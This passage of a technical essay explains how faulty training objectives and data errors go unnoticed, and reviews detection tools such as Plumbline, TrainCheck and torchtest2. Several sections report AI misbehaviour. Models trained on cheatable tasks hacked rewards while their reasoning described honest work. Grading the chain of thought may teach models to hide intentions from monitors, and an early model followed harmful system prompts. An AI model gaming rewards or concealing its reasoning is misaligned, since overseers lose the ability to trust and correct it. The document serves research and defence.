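where π is the probability that the model in training gives to the continuation, ρ is its probability under the original model, and β is a positive constant. The second term penalizes the model for moving away from the original. The labelers judged only style, and the team relied on this penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

While the team was reorganizing the code, a bug flipped the sign of the reward. This would usually produce incoherent text, because reversing all of R gives −s + β log(π/ρ), which rewards continuations to which the original model assigns low probability. But the same bug also flipped the sign of the penalty. The simplest reading is that two reversals of the penalty cancelled, so the program maximized −s − β log(π/ρ).

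Ziegler and colleagues give a formula that explains why the text stayed fluent. With the correct objective, the best possible model gives each continuation a probability proportional to ρ · e^(s/β). Reversing s changes this to ρ · e^(−s/β), but the factor ρ stays the same, and it is tiny for gibberish.

Suppose the original model writes an offensive continuation once in 1,000 attempts and a particular kind of gibberish once in 10²⁰. Both score −2, everything else scores 0, and β = 0.2. The reversed objective makes both e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times more likely relative to everything else. Offensive text rises from 0.1% of the output to 96%, while gibberish remains practically impossible.

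The team had told the labelers to rate sexually explicit text very low. The model quickly learned to write only sexually explicit text, even when the passage it had to continue was innocent. The team was asleep during the run and discovered the problem only after training had finished. Their paper suggests letting any labeler stop a run, just as workers at Toyota can pull a cord to stop production.

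The result was worse because the rest of the system worked properly. The better the reward model predicted what people disliked, the more reliably training could produce it. The starting score also couldn't reveal the error, because the team had scaled s to average 0 on the original model's text, so s and −s both averaged 0 at the start.

### What can preserve some of the intended behavior

The sign flip also suggests an objection to the argument. The developers wanted fluent English, among other things, and the model still wrote it. A wrong objective need not destroy all of the intended behavior, because the starting model, the penalty and other loss terms can all preserve some of it.

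The penalty preserves the original model's behavior, good or bad, to the extent that the reward doesn't outweigh it. Two continuations with equal scores keep their relative odds, but a score difference of 2 changes the odds by a factor of e^(2/β). In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, researchers trained open models on tasks where the models could earn rewards by cheating. With a penalty of this kind, the models misbehaved less often on other tasks than they did without it. They still learned to cheat, but their written reasoning described an honest attempt at the problem, which made the cheating harder to recognize there.

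Knowledge from pretraining can survive because fine-tuning is short and covers only some topics. But behavior that the coded objective doesn't cover can still change, since the same weights produce it. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) reports an extreme case in which fine-tuning a strong reward model on 1,000 harmful preference pairs from one domain reversed its preferences in seven others. The reversal was more complete than the one the same data produced in the language model from which the reward model was built. A file with preferred and rejected answers swapped might have a similar effect on topics outside the file.

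Correct loss terms help most when they compete with the faulty one for the same behavior. Suppose a correct term pulls a weight toward 1 and a faulty term, a tenth as strong, pulls it toward −1:

(w − 1)²/2 + 0.1(w + 1)²/2

The minimum is at w = 0.82, close to the intended value. A large network often doesn't have to compromise between the two terms like this. If they apply to different kinds of prompts, the network can learn to distinguish the prompts and satisfy both terms. The faulty term then determines the network's behavior on the prompts where it applies.

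These replies show that a wrong objective does not always ruin a model. The argument itself still holds, because in each case the model shows the intended behavior only where the starting weights or the coded objective already contain it.

### Why a slightly wrong objective gives plausible models

Most wrong objectives are less extreme than a reversed sign, and they agree with the intended one on many answers. Let C be the coded score of an answer and I its intended score, both measured in standard deviations from the starting model's average. If the two are jointly normal with correlation r, then

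I = rC + √(1 − r²) · Z

where Z is a normal variable with average 0 that is independent of C. Selecting answers for C tells us nothing about Z. If selection raises the average of C by c standard deviations, it therefore raises the average of I by r × c.

Suppose a program generates 100 answers and keeps the one with the highest coded score. On average, that score is 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. The table shows the average gain in the intended score and the share of ordinary answers whose intended score is lower than that.

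| Correlation r | Gain in the intended score | Ordinary answers it beats |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct objective) | 2.51 | 99% |
| 0.9 | 2.26 | 99% |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 90% |
| 0 | 0 | 50% |
| −1 (reversed sign) | −2.51 | 1% |

With r = 0.9, the mistake loses a tenth of the possible improvement. The answers are still far better than before, and a reader would need a correct run for comparison to notice that anything is missing. Even at r = 0.5, the result looks like a success. At r = 0, selection has no effect on the intended score, so the answers are as plausible as the starting model's. Random rewards are an example of this case. At r = −1, the same selection pressure produces the same gain in the coded score, but the answers are worse than 99% of ordinary ones.

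The same rule applies to training with a penalty. If C replaces s in the formula for the best possible model, the average of C rises by 1/β and the average of I rises by r/β.

In one experiment, Ziegler and colleagues replaced the labelers with a classifier trained on Amazon reviews. The model still learned to write cheerful text, but labelers preferred a model trained on human choices in 77% of comparisons. In a summarization task, labelers preferred summaries from a model trained on human choices to human-written ones 84% of the time for news articles and 96% for Reddit posts. That model had mostly learned to copy whole sentences from the source. Labelers could check copied sentences quickly, and the team concluded that they had not judged quality in the way it wanted. Copied sentences are usually accurate, however. In a small check by the team, 29 of 30 news summaries contained no unsupported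 statement, compared with 19 of 30 from a model trained on human summaries.

The calculation relies on the scores staying jointly normal, and strong optimization can lead a model to produce answers for which nobody has checked this assumption. Ziegler and colleagues let their sentiment model move 10 nats away from the original (a nat is a unit of difference between probability distributions). If the scores are normal, this can raise the average coded score by √20, or about 4.5, standard deviations. The original model would reach that level about once in 250,000 answers, and the reward model had learned from labels on only about 20,000 continuations.

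Rare answers can determine the outcome when the best answer is picked from a large number. Suppose the coded score C and the intended score I have a correlation of 0.9 among ordinary answers, but one answer in 10,000 is gibberish with C = 8 and I = −5. The overall correlation is still 0.89. If we pick the answer with the highest C out of 100, it is gibberish only 1% of the time, so the average result is nearly as good as without gibberish. Among 100,000 answers, the highest C almost always belongs to gibberish, because no ordinary answer is likely to reach 8.

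Something like this happened when Ziegler and colleagues trained a smaller model on the review classifier's score with no penalty. The model produced strings such as "easily easily easily" instead of cheerful sentences. A correlation measured on ordinary answers can therefore justify confidence in mild selection, but it is weak evidence about a long run with a weak penalty.

### Clipping the loss instead of the gradient

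An error in the objective can also be as small as one misplaced function. The division by length in GRPO was one example. *A Recipe for Training Neural Networks* describes another, in which a programmer means to clip the gradients but clips the loss instead, so training ignores the outliers.

With clipped gradients, an unusual example still has some influence. Clipping the loss at 1 changes the loss for each photograph to

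min(−log p, 1)

This loss is constant when p is below 1/e, or about 0.37, so its slope there is zero. A photograph that the network gets badly wrong therefore has no effect on the weights, although with the correct loss it would have one of the largest effects.

The arrow classifier starts with p near 0.5 and a loss near 0.69, so every photograph contributes to the updates at first. Suppose 95 arrows in 100 are straight, and the other five are curved in a way that makes them resemble arrows pointing the opposite way. As the network learns the straight arrows, p for the curved ones drops below 0.37, and they stop contributing. They contribute again only if updates from other photographs happen to raise their p above 0.37. Training ends with 95% accuracy and a reported loss of about 0.05, because each curved arrow adds at most 1 to the sum. The correct loss would keep adjusting the network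 toward a feature that separates the curved arrows from the straight ones.

The faulty program may do better than the correct one if those five photographs are mislabeled straight arrows, which the network should ignore. With ten classes, the mistake is obvious because nothing trains. An untrained network has a loss of about 2.30, which is above the limit, so all the slopes are zero.

### A missing end token

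In the GLM-5.3-Flash code that Wen and colleagues checked, the objective lacked only the token that ends each reply.

Training can make the model worse at stopping, rather than just failing to teach it when to stop. The end token is never the target here, so the gradient of the loss with respect to its logit is always positive, and every position included in the loss pushes that logit down slightly. Whether the finished model stops at the right point depends on how well it had learned to do so before this training and how much of that learning the training undoes.

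The problem would barely show in the average loss even if the average included the end token. Suppose a reply has 200 tokens with an average loss of 1.0, and the model gives the end token a probability of only 1% where it belongs. That token has a loss of 4.6, which raises the average over all 201 tokens only to 1.018. A user, however, would notice the model rambling on after its first answer.

Wen and colleagues detect such errors without training anything. They run every conversation through the training code and compare the resulting tokens and labels with a reference built from the model's official template.

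### Rewards that favored the wrong thing

Since 2025, AI companies have described several cases in which the rewards or data for released models differed from what they intended. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a reward that was meant to encourage a playful, "nerdy" personality in ChatGPT but also favored metaphors about creatures. In an audit, the reward tended to score answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" above other answers to the same problem in 76.2% of the datasets.

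After the launch of GPT-5.1, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. The nerdy personality later accounted for 2.5% of responses and 66.7% of the goblin mentions. During training, mentions grew by nearly the same proportion in samples without the nerdy prompt as in samples with it, although the reward applied only to samples with the prompt. OpenAI attributes part of the spread to a loop in which a model's answers became fine-tuning data for later training.

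This fits the correlation calculation. Most of what the reward encouraged was the intended style, and the remainder was harmless enough that the people who first investigated it weren't alarmed. No failing evaluation or unusual training metric pointed to the cause. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before the company traced the problem, and that model showed the habit too.

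### Rewards that depended on the model's reasoning

Other mistakes made the reward depend on an input that should have been excluded. Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer, and developers read it for signs of misbehavior. If the reward depends on that text, the model may learn to leave out incriminating thoughts without changing its behavior.

Anthropic reported in its April 2026 risk update for Claude Mythos Preview that a technical error had given reward code access to the chain of thought in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes. The affected episodes involved office tasks, computer use through a graphical interface, and a small set of science and mathematics tasks. The error also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic is uncertain how much it changed the models' reasoning, but considers it plausible that it had some effect on their ability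 to keep secrets.

Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* notes that an earlier, separate error had exposed the reasoning of Opus 4.6 in far fewer episodes. It argues that someone who read 100 random inputs to the reward code, and knew what to look for, would probably have caught the larger error. With 8% of episodes affected, a random sample of 100 has only a 0.02% chance of containing none of them. For the smaller error, which affected fewer than one episode in 10,000, such a sample has at most a 1% chance of including an example. An automated test could cover more episodes by changing only the chain of thought and checking whether the reward changes.

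OpenAI built an automated system to detect accidental grading of a model's chain of thought during reinforcement learning, and found it in training runs for several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* reports no clear loss in how well monitors can read the models' reasoning, but does not rule out effects that are harder to measure.

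Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees and explains what such effects might look like. The affected grader scored 1.5% of the episodes for GPT-5.4 Thinking. If the model mentioned a harmful goal in one of every thousand of those episodes, and the grader lowered the reward only then, training might teach the model to stop mentioning the goal without changing the average reward or the monitoring score. The reviewer puts the probability that training suppressed such statements at perhaps 3%.

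### Training data that differed from the plan

Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in 2025, Anthropic found that early versions would follow harmful instructions in a system prompt, the text a developer uses to set up the model for an application. In simulations, they agreed to buy fentanyl and stolen identities on the dark web. Anthropic then discovered that it had accidentally left out the only fine-tuning dataset with harmful system prompts. It doesn't consider this the sole cause, and it made several changes to training to correct the behavior. As with the missing end token, the loss on the remaining data could not reveal the omission.

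A second mistake in the same model's data directly illustrates compensation that serves the coded objective. The pretraining data contained about 150,000 transcripts from a published experiment in which Claude models received fictional instructions from their developer. Among other things, the instructions required them to dismiss animal welfare concerns to benefit an invented company, Jones Foods. The transcripts appeared without the system prompts that explained this setting.

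A model can predict such transcripts better if it fills in the missing instructions itself. An early version of Opus 4 learned to do that. When prompted in the experiment's format, it sometimes recited instructions about Jones Foods that nobody had given it. Extra training based on an older model's answers removed most of this behavior, but Anthropic could no longer rely on tests related to the experiment for Opus 4.

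Anthropic saw a later model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, mention the same fictional instructions but decline to follow them. The final version rarely mentioned them, but researchers still found references to Jones Foods when they translated its internal activations into text.

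## How much a successful run proves

Most of the errors in the last section would not show up in the loss curve, but a normal curve is still some evidence that the code is correct. The strength of that evidence depends on how often faulty programs also produce runs that look fine. Some researchers estimate this by deliberately adding bugs to working programs. Others check the code of real training runs against a reference.

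### Bugs added on purpose

In *How Do Injected Bugs Affect Deep Learning?*, Jia, Zhong and colleagues used a small network that labels film reviews as positive or negative, written separately for the Theano, TensorFlow and Keras libraries. A tool made one small change at a time to lines that run during training, either in the program or in the library, such as turning a plus into a minus, True into False, or 0 into 1. The team trained each of the 1,832 resulting faulty versions.

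| Library | Faulty versions | Ran normally | Crashed | Never finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theano | 517 | 297 (57%) | 217 | 3 |
| TensorFlow | 461 | 266 (58%) | 195 | 0 |
| Keras | 854 | 538 (63%) | 315 | 1 |

The versions that ran normally had a median accuracy close to that of the clean code. The difference was not statistically significant with Theano or TensorFlow. With Keras, it was significant until the team removed five impossible accuracy values, including 884,543 from a version that multiplied instead of dividing when calculating the accuracy.

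Some bugs did damage, such as skipping the activation function, which lowered accuracy, and raising the learning rate from 0.001 to 1.001. Training time was sometimes a better clue to a bug than accuracy. For example, cutting the batch size from 64 to 32 raised the training time from about 60 seconds to 100.

The type of change mattered too. When the tool added 1 to a number or flipped a True or False, 75% to 87% of the versions ran normally. Most versions crashed when it changed "in" to "not in", because such conditions often determine whether the program reaches an error message. A mistake in an objective can easily be a wrong number or setting, which rarely causes a crash.

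The share of faulty versions that ran normally doesn't measure how often training compensates for bugs. Some changes had no effect, such as one that made the program take a different branch containing the same line of code. The team also trained each faulty version only once, so it could not tell a small loss of accuracy from chance. One change seemed to improve accuracy, but the improvement disappeared when the team ran that version ten more times. All the results also come from one small classifier.

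In *Deep4ge*, Jahan (2026) excluded the harmless changes by keeping only bugs that significantly changed a program's accuracy over 15 training runs. The collection has 9,845 faulty and 4,382 correct runs of 59 programs from the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow. Jahan trained two standard classifiers to tell faulty runs from correct ones and tested them on programs not used in their training.

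The measure was balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faulty runs that a classifier flags and the share of correct runs that it passes. Guessing gives 0.5. The classifiers reached 0.54 and 0.60 using 30 measurements from the end of each run, including loss, accuracy and gradient sizes, and 0.57 and 0.60 using the whole run. So even when a bug is known to change the result, someone who does not know how well the program should do can tell little from the records of a run about whether the program is faulty. Jahan did not tune the classifiers, so better ones might score higher. Some of the "correct" programs may also contain faults, because Jahan checked only that they ran and trained.

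### Real training code compared with a reference

In September and October 2026, Wen and colleagues used Plumbline to search three training frameworks and five recently released language models for faults that nobody had deliberately introduced.

Plumbline compares each part of a run with a reference that the code under test did not produce. The reference is the official template for the training conversations, the original file for the loaded weights, and a separate, higher-precision calculation for the optimizer's update. Where no rounding is involved, the part must match its reference exactly. Plumbline also includes full training runs, which it calls convergence checks. A run passes if it follows its recipe and trains stably to the end, which is roughly what most developers look for.

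The team found 61 problems, counting one cause in one framework as one problem, and 32 of them were silent.

| What went wrong | Problems | Silent |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens or loss masks differ from the official release | 12 | 11 |
| Layers fail when the program splits them across processors, packs documents together or uses other routines | 14 | 6 |
| Failures at particular text lengths | 9 | 1 |
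| Optimizer updates get lost or go wrong | 7 | 4 |
| A resumed run differs from the saved one | 5 | 5 |
| Converting the model's files changes the model | 10 | 5 |
| Jobs on several machines hang or do not start | 4 | 0 |

At least 16 of the 32 silent problems were in runs that passed their convergence checks. Comparison with a reference found 29 of the 32 first, reading the code found two, and the convergence checks found one. The convergence checks were the first to find 20 of the 29 problems that were not silent.

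The count of 29 partly reflects the order of work, because many of the comparisons need no training and happen early. It also follows partly from the definition of a silent problem, which is one that leaves the run going with a falling loss. The 16 problems in runs that passed are better evidence, because a developer who looked only at the run would have accepted it.

One of the silent problems was that the code for resuming an interrupted run of GLM-5.3-Flash did not restore the optimizer's step count. Adam, for example, uses that count to correct for averages that start at zero. If the count restarts at 1 while the averages are already full, then with the usual settings the correction multiplies the average gradient by 10 and the square root of the average squared gradient by about 32. Adam divides the first by the second, so the next step is only about a third of its proper size. In the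 GLM run, the resumed loss was as much as 3.7% away from the loss of a run without a break. Two runs without a break never differed from each other by more than 0.02%. This comparison made the error obvious, but a developer with only the resumed run would have had no reason to suspect it.

These counts do not measure the share of all training runs that contain a fault. The team chose new models because the code that supports them is also new, and new code probably has more errors than code that many people have used.

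### The probability of a fault after a good run

Suppose one training program in ten has a fault that matters, and a correct program produces a run that looks fine 95% of the time. The other 5% look bad for reasons such as a poorly chosen learning rate. Out of 1,000 programs, 900 are correct, and 855 of these produce runs that look fine.

If half of the 100 faulty programs also produce good-looking runs, 50 of the 905 good-looking runs come from faulty code. A good-looking run therefore lowers the probability of a fault from 10% to 5.5%. If 90 of the faulty programs produce good-looking runs, the probability falls only to 9.5% (90 out of 945), and the developer learns almost nothing from the run.

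This is Bayes' rule. With F for a fault and G for a good-looking run,

P(F | G) = P(G | F) P(F) / [P(G | F) P(F) + P(G | no F) P(no F)]

The table applies the rule to other cases, and also to runs that look bad.

| Faulty programs whose run looks fine | Probability of a fault after a good-looking run | After a bad-looking run |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.2% | 67% |
| 50% | 5.5% | 53% |
| 90% | 9.5% | 18% |
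| 95% | 10% | 10% |

In the last row, faulty and correct programs look fine equally often, so the run provides no evidence either way.

It is hard to say which row applies to real programs. The injected bugs that caused crashes can be left out, because developers would fix those before judging whether a run had succeeded. Among the 1,101 versions that ran normally, Jia and colleagues counted only 50 with unusually low accuracy. That suggests that more than 90% of faulty programs that run normally also reach normal accuracy, but the figure includes changes that had no effect, and "unusually low" was relative to the other faulty versions.

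Jahan's bugs all had an effect. If a classifier with a balanced accuracy of 0.60 is equally good at recognizing faulty and correct runs, it passes 40% of the faulty ones and 60% of the correct ones. If the probability of a fault was 10% before the test, passing lowers it to 6.9%. At least half of Plumbline's silent problems passed. None of these estimates suggests that a good-looking run rules out most silent faults.

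Repeating the run does not help much, because every run uses the same code and the results are therefore not independent. If they were, ten good-looking runs in the 50% case would lower the probability of a fault to 0.02%. But a fault that left no visible sign the first time will probably leave none the next time, even with a different random seed. The CBOW bug went uncorrected in popular libraries through seven years of good-looking runs.

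### Why errors in the objective are harder to see

Errors in the objective belong near the 90% row, because the loss is about as likely to fall with the wrong objective as with the right one. The same is true of a good held-out score if the faulty code also computes that score.

Plumbline's results fit this. Tokens and loss masks determine what a language model learns to predict, and 11 of the 12 problems with them were silent, compared with 21 of the other 49. Errors in resuming a run were silent just as often, though, so silent failure is not unique to errors in the objective.

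The remaining sign is output that looks plausible to a reader. This can be strong evidence against a gross error. Anyone who read the output of OpenAI's model with the reversed reward would have known at once that something was wrong. Plausible output is much weaker evidence when the score the code computes mostly agrees with the intended one.

A good result can be evidence of a data leak. Suppose that one program in a hundred has a leak, and that an unusually good score occurs in 40% of programs with a leak but only 2% of those without. Such a score raises the probability of a leak from 1% to 0.004/(0.004 + 0.0198), or 17%. Developers tend to investigate bad results more than good ones, so they are likely to miss the leak.

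### Why lists of known bugs are misleading

Bug reports can understate the share of faults that training hides, because somebody has to notice a bug before reporting it. Suppose there are 100 faults that visibly harm training and 100 that training hides, and people report 80 of the first group and 10 of the second. The hidden faults make up half of the total but only 11% of the reported bugs.

Jia and colleagues realized this after finishing their study, and called it a survival bias in research on real bugs. It affects most collections of silent errors. For *Training with Confidence*, Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) gathered 88 silent errors from bug reports, forums and published accounts of large training runs. They selected errors that somebody had already diagnosed, because many of the other reports were incomplete or poorly understood. That is sensible for studying causes, but it leaves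 out every error that nobody has noticed or explained.

Injecting bugs avoids the problem only if researchers keep the bugs that seem to have no effect. Jahan dropped bugs that did not change accuracy significantly, reasoning that the changed program was probably equivalent to the original. But some of the dropped programs may have contained real faults that training had compensated for. Jahan's test would exclude a classifier trained with swapped color channels, for example, because it is as accurate as a correct one until it receives images with the channels in the right order.

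The same bias makes bug-finding tools look better than they are. A tool that finds 90% of known errors may find far fewer of the unknown ones, because the known errors are those that left a trace someone could follow.

### Tests before the network has adapted

A network compensates for a fault by changing its weights, so it cannot compensate before the first update. After that, the fault can quickly become harder to detect from the loss. In Jahan's records, the median loss of runs with badly chosen starting weights began far above that of correct runs but fell to a similar level by about the 13th epoch (pass through the training data). For runs with bad settings, such as a wrong learning rate, this took about seven epochs.

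However, checking a run early is not enough by itself. Jahan's classifiers did no better with data from the first epoch than with data from any later one. A developer also needs to know the correct values, some of which can be calculated in advance.

An untrained classifier should give roughly the same probability to each of its n classes, so its loss should be about ln n. This is 0.69 for the arrow classifier and about 10.8 for a language model with GPT-2's 50,257 tokens. *A Recipe for Training Neural Networks* recommends checking this value before training. If the arrow program sums the loss over its batch of 32 examples without dividing by 32, the first loss is about 22 instead of 0.69. Adam would cancel this factor during training, but the error would still be visible in the first loss.

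An already trained model should start further training at the same loss its developers can measure with the official code. A starting loss of 17.08 could therefore have exposed the transposed matrices in gpt-oss-20b.

Many faults leave the starting loss unchanged. If the labels "left" and "right" are swapped, a network that gives both a probability of 0.5 still has a loss of 0.69. The gradient-accumulation error doesn't change the starting loss either. Every token has a loss of about 10.8 at the start, so the average is also about 10.8, even if the tokens are weighted incorrectly.

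The expected initial loss of ln n for a classifier with n classes is only approximate. *torchtest2* found that the standard code for EfficientNet, an image classifier, started with a loss two to six times ln n when set up for ten classes, because the starting weights made the untrained network too confident. Those weights are a questionable default, but people use the model successfully.

**The gradient.** A more accurate version of the test that Ng and Bottou recommended moves a weight by a small amount h in both directions and compares the computed slope with

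(f(w + h) − f(w − h)) / 2h

Doing this for every weight would take two loss calculations per weight, which is too slow for a large model. The developer can instead move all the weights together in a random direction v and compare the loss's rate of change along v with g·v. The calculation needs high precision because it subtracts two nearly equal losses.

In the *torchtest2* experiments, a gradient check caught an error that four simpler testing methods missed, a missing factor in a hand-written backward pass. But the check only confirms that the gradient matches the loss in the code, so it will still pass if that loss is wrong and its gradient is computed correctly.

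**One step against a reference.** If another program trains the same model and developers have reason to trust it, they can give both programs the same weights and data and compare a single step. Plumbline does this for each group of weights, using

s = ‖g − g_ref‖ / ‖g_ref‖

where g is the gradient from the code under test and g_ref is the one from the reference. If a group's gradient is eight times too large, s is 7. The loss at that step would be exactly right, because the fault affects only the gradient.

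Rounding makes even correct programs differ a little, so the test needs a threshold. Plumbline first measures how much results vary between identical runs and between levels of precision. It reports a failure when s is more than four times the larger of these two variations. In the runs that Wen and colleagues examined, steps without a known defect reached at most 3.44 times that level, and failed steps with a known defect reached at least 4.35 times. The gap is narrow, and the test would miss a fault that changes results less than rounding does.

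*TTrace* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) shows how much time such a comparison can save. It describes a bug that selected the wrong word vectors when a program split its layers across several processors. The loss curve took 4,000 steps, or more than six hours, to differ by 3% from that of a correct program. The paper's tool compares the numbers inside the two programs after a single step. To find the layer at fault, it gives each layer the same input in both programs, so an error in one layer cannot spread to the next. The tool found 11 known bugs and three new ones in Megatron-LM, a widely used training framework.

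A developer often knows that some inputs, such as the other photographs in a batch, must not affect a given output. The backward-pass test for mixed-up examples detects these forbidden connections by their nonzero gradients. They are usually easy to detect before training, but training might teach the network to ignore them.

One cannot compute a slope for tokens directly because they are whole numbers, so *torchtest2* replaces one example in a batch with a copy of another and checks that the outputs for the remaining examples stay the same. This test found a bug in GCViT, an image classifier in a popular model library. The code repeated a list of image summaries in the wrong order, so parts of one image were processed with the summary of another. Changing the other images in the batch shifted an image's outputs by up to 0.01, compared with an average output size of 0.21. In a comparable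 model without the bug, the shift was at most 0.0000001. According to *torchtest2*, the loss and accuracy curves could not have revealed the bug.

Many networks start with certain layers set to zero, which blocks the influence of inputs that will matter later. If an input seems to have no effect, *torchtest2* therefore tests it again after one update.

### Fitting a single batch

A popular test gives the network every chance to adapt to errors. The developer trains the network on a few examples, sometimes only two, until the loss is near zero. If it cannot memorize two photographs, something is wrong with the code.

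The test is useful for finding faults that stop learning altogether, but a network with the wrong objective can easily pass it. If the labels are swapped, the network learns the wrong answers for both photographs and the loss still goes to zero. The test also misses faults that the network can compensate for.

*torchtest2* compares this test with its own 18 checks, run on one batch before training starts. The table gives the share of injected faults that each method found in 191 models that had not been used to tune the tool. A fault counts as found only if it made the method raise an alarm that it did not raise for the unmodified model.

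| Injected fault | *torchtest2* checks | Fitting one batch |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate set to zero | 94% | 96% |
| Invalid numbers in the gradient | 94% | 100% |
| Last layer missing from the optimizer | 94% | 2% |
| Half of the input ignored | 98% | 0% |
| Attention mask ignored | 84% | 0% |
| Examples mixed within the batch | 61% | 0% |
| All faults tested | 78% | 22% |

Checking that a network can fit one batch is a good way to find out if it fails to learn, but is nearly useless for finding faults that don't prevent learning. *A Recipe for Training Neural Networks* suggests plotting the labels and predictions side by side during the test. If the labels are swapped, the predictions will match the swapped labels, so the developer won't see the error in the plot without also looking at the photographs.

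### The reach of automatic checks

The 78% refers to faults that the tool's developer chose to inject, mostly in the model itself. Real bugs are often outside the model. *torchtest2* examines 28 PyTorch problems from Stack Overflow that other researchers had reproduced. Thirteen caused an error message and six were questions rather than bugs. Of the nine silent bugs, only three were of a kind the tool could detect, and it flagged all three. The others, such as faulty accuracy calculations, were outside the model.

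Jiang and colleagues' TrainCheck covers more of the training program. It monitors the program during training and checks its behavior against a set of rules. For example, an optimizer step should change the weights, and the program should clear old gradients before computing new ones.

TrainCheck infers its rules automatically by recording short runs of trusted programs, such as a framework's official examples, and finding relations that hold in them. It then determines when each relation applies, and discards any for which it cannot find a clear condition. It can apply the remaining rules to other programs that use the same framework.

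One of these rules would have caught an error in 2022, when Hugging Face was training BLOOM-176B, a language model with 176 billion weights, on 384 processors. The program divided most layers among several processors but gave each processor a full copy of the small normalization layers. These copies should have stayed identical, but a bug in the optimizer clipped their gradients on only one processor, so they slowly diverged.

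The loss and accuracy looked normal, and the error went unnoticed for ten days. Each processor could keep working with its own copy, and the damage appeared only when someone had to merge the copies into one model. When Jiang and colleagues reproduced the bug in a small model, merging raised the test loss by 2.7% after 2,000 steps and by 4.7% after 4,000.

TrainCheck learned from a run on two processors that copies of certain weights should be equal, and it detected the reproduced bug at the third step. A tool that kept only the most common patterns would have discarded this rule, because 38 pairs of weights differed for every pair that matched in the recorded run. Most layers were meant to differ between processors.

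Jiang and colleagues tested TrainCheck on 20 real silent errors. It detected 18 within one training step of the fault taking effect. Methods that monitored the loss, accuracy and gradient size detected two, both in models that had stopped learning entirely. TrainCheck missed an error that ended training too early, because it does not track ordinary numbers such as the planned step count. It also missed one that damaged the saved file after correct training. It later found six new bugs in public libraries.

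The two tools overlap very little. Eighteen of those 20 errors are publicly available, and by its own classification *torchtest2* can detect only three of them. TrainCheck, however, needs a similar program that already works, which may not exist for a new design. *Beyond Loss and Accuracy* (Jiang and Huang, 2026), a talk given in March 2026, still described the usual monitoring of training as coarse and noisy.

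### Faults that require a statement of the intention

All of these methods compare the code with an outside reference. TrainCheck uses patterns found in other programs, *torchtest2* uses general rules about how models should behave, and Plumbline uses the official release. They can find an error in the objective only if the reference covers the objective. The official template for GLM-5.3-Flash showed where a reply ends, so Plumbline could detect that the end token was missing from the loss.

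Checking a model's layers by comparing training steps requires an independent implementation as a reference. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had none that Plumbline could use, so the comparison could not show whether its layers were correct. If the framework and the reference share code, they also share its bugs, and the comparison passes despite them.

A project's own goals usually have no official reference to check against. For example, no official file specifies how often a playful chatbot should mention goblins. The arrow classifier with swapped labels would pass every test described above. Its loss starts at 0.69, its gradients are correct for the labels it receives, its results match those of a reference program that reads the same labels, no photograph affects the prediction for another, and it can memorize a batch.

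To find the mistake, someone has to determine the correct labels without relying on the code. A person could note which way the arrow points in each of 20 photographs and compare these notes with the labels that reach the loss calculation. If the labels were swapped, the first photograph would be enough to show it. For a similar reason, *A Recipe for Training Neural Networks* advises looking at the data immediately before it enters the network, after all the loading and augmentation code has run.

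Detecting rarer mistakes takes a larger sample. Suppose a fault gives 5% of the photographs the wrong label. The chance of finding no wrong labels in 20 randomly chosen photographs is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. For 60 photographs, it is about 5%. If the probability of such a fault was initially 10%, and correct code never produces a mismatch, finding none in 20 photographs lowers that probability to 3.8%, and finding none in 60 lowers it to 0.5%. If nine in ten such faults don't visibly affect training, a good-looking run alone would have lowered it only to about 9.5%.

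The separate answers have to be right. If the person who writes them misunderstands which arrows count as "left", and the code contains the same mistake, the two will agree even though both are wrong.
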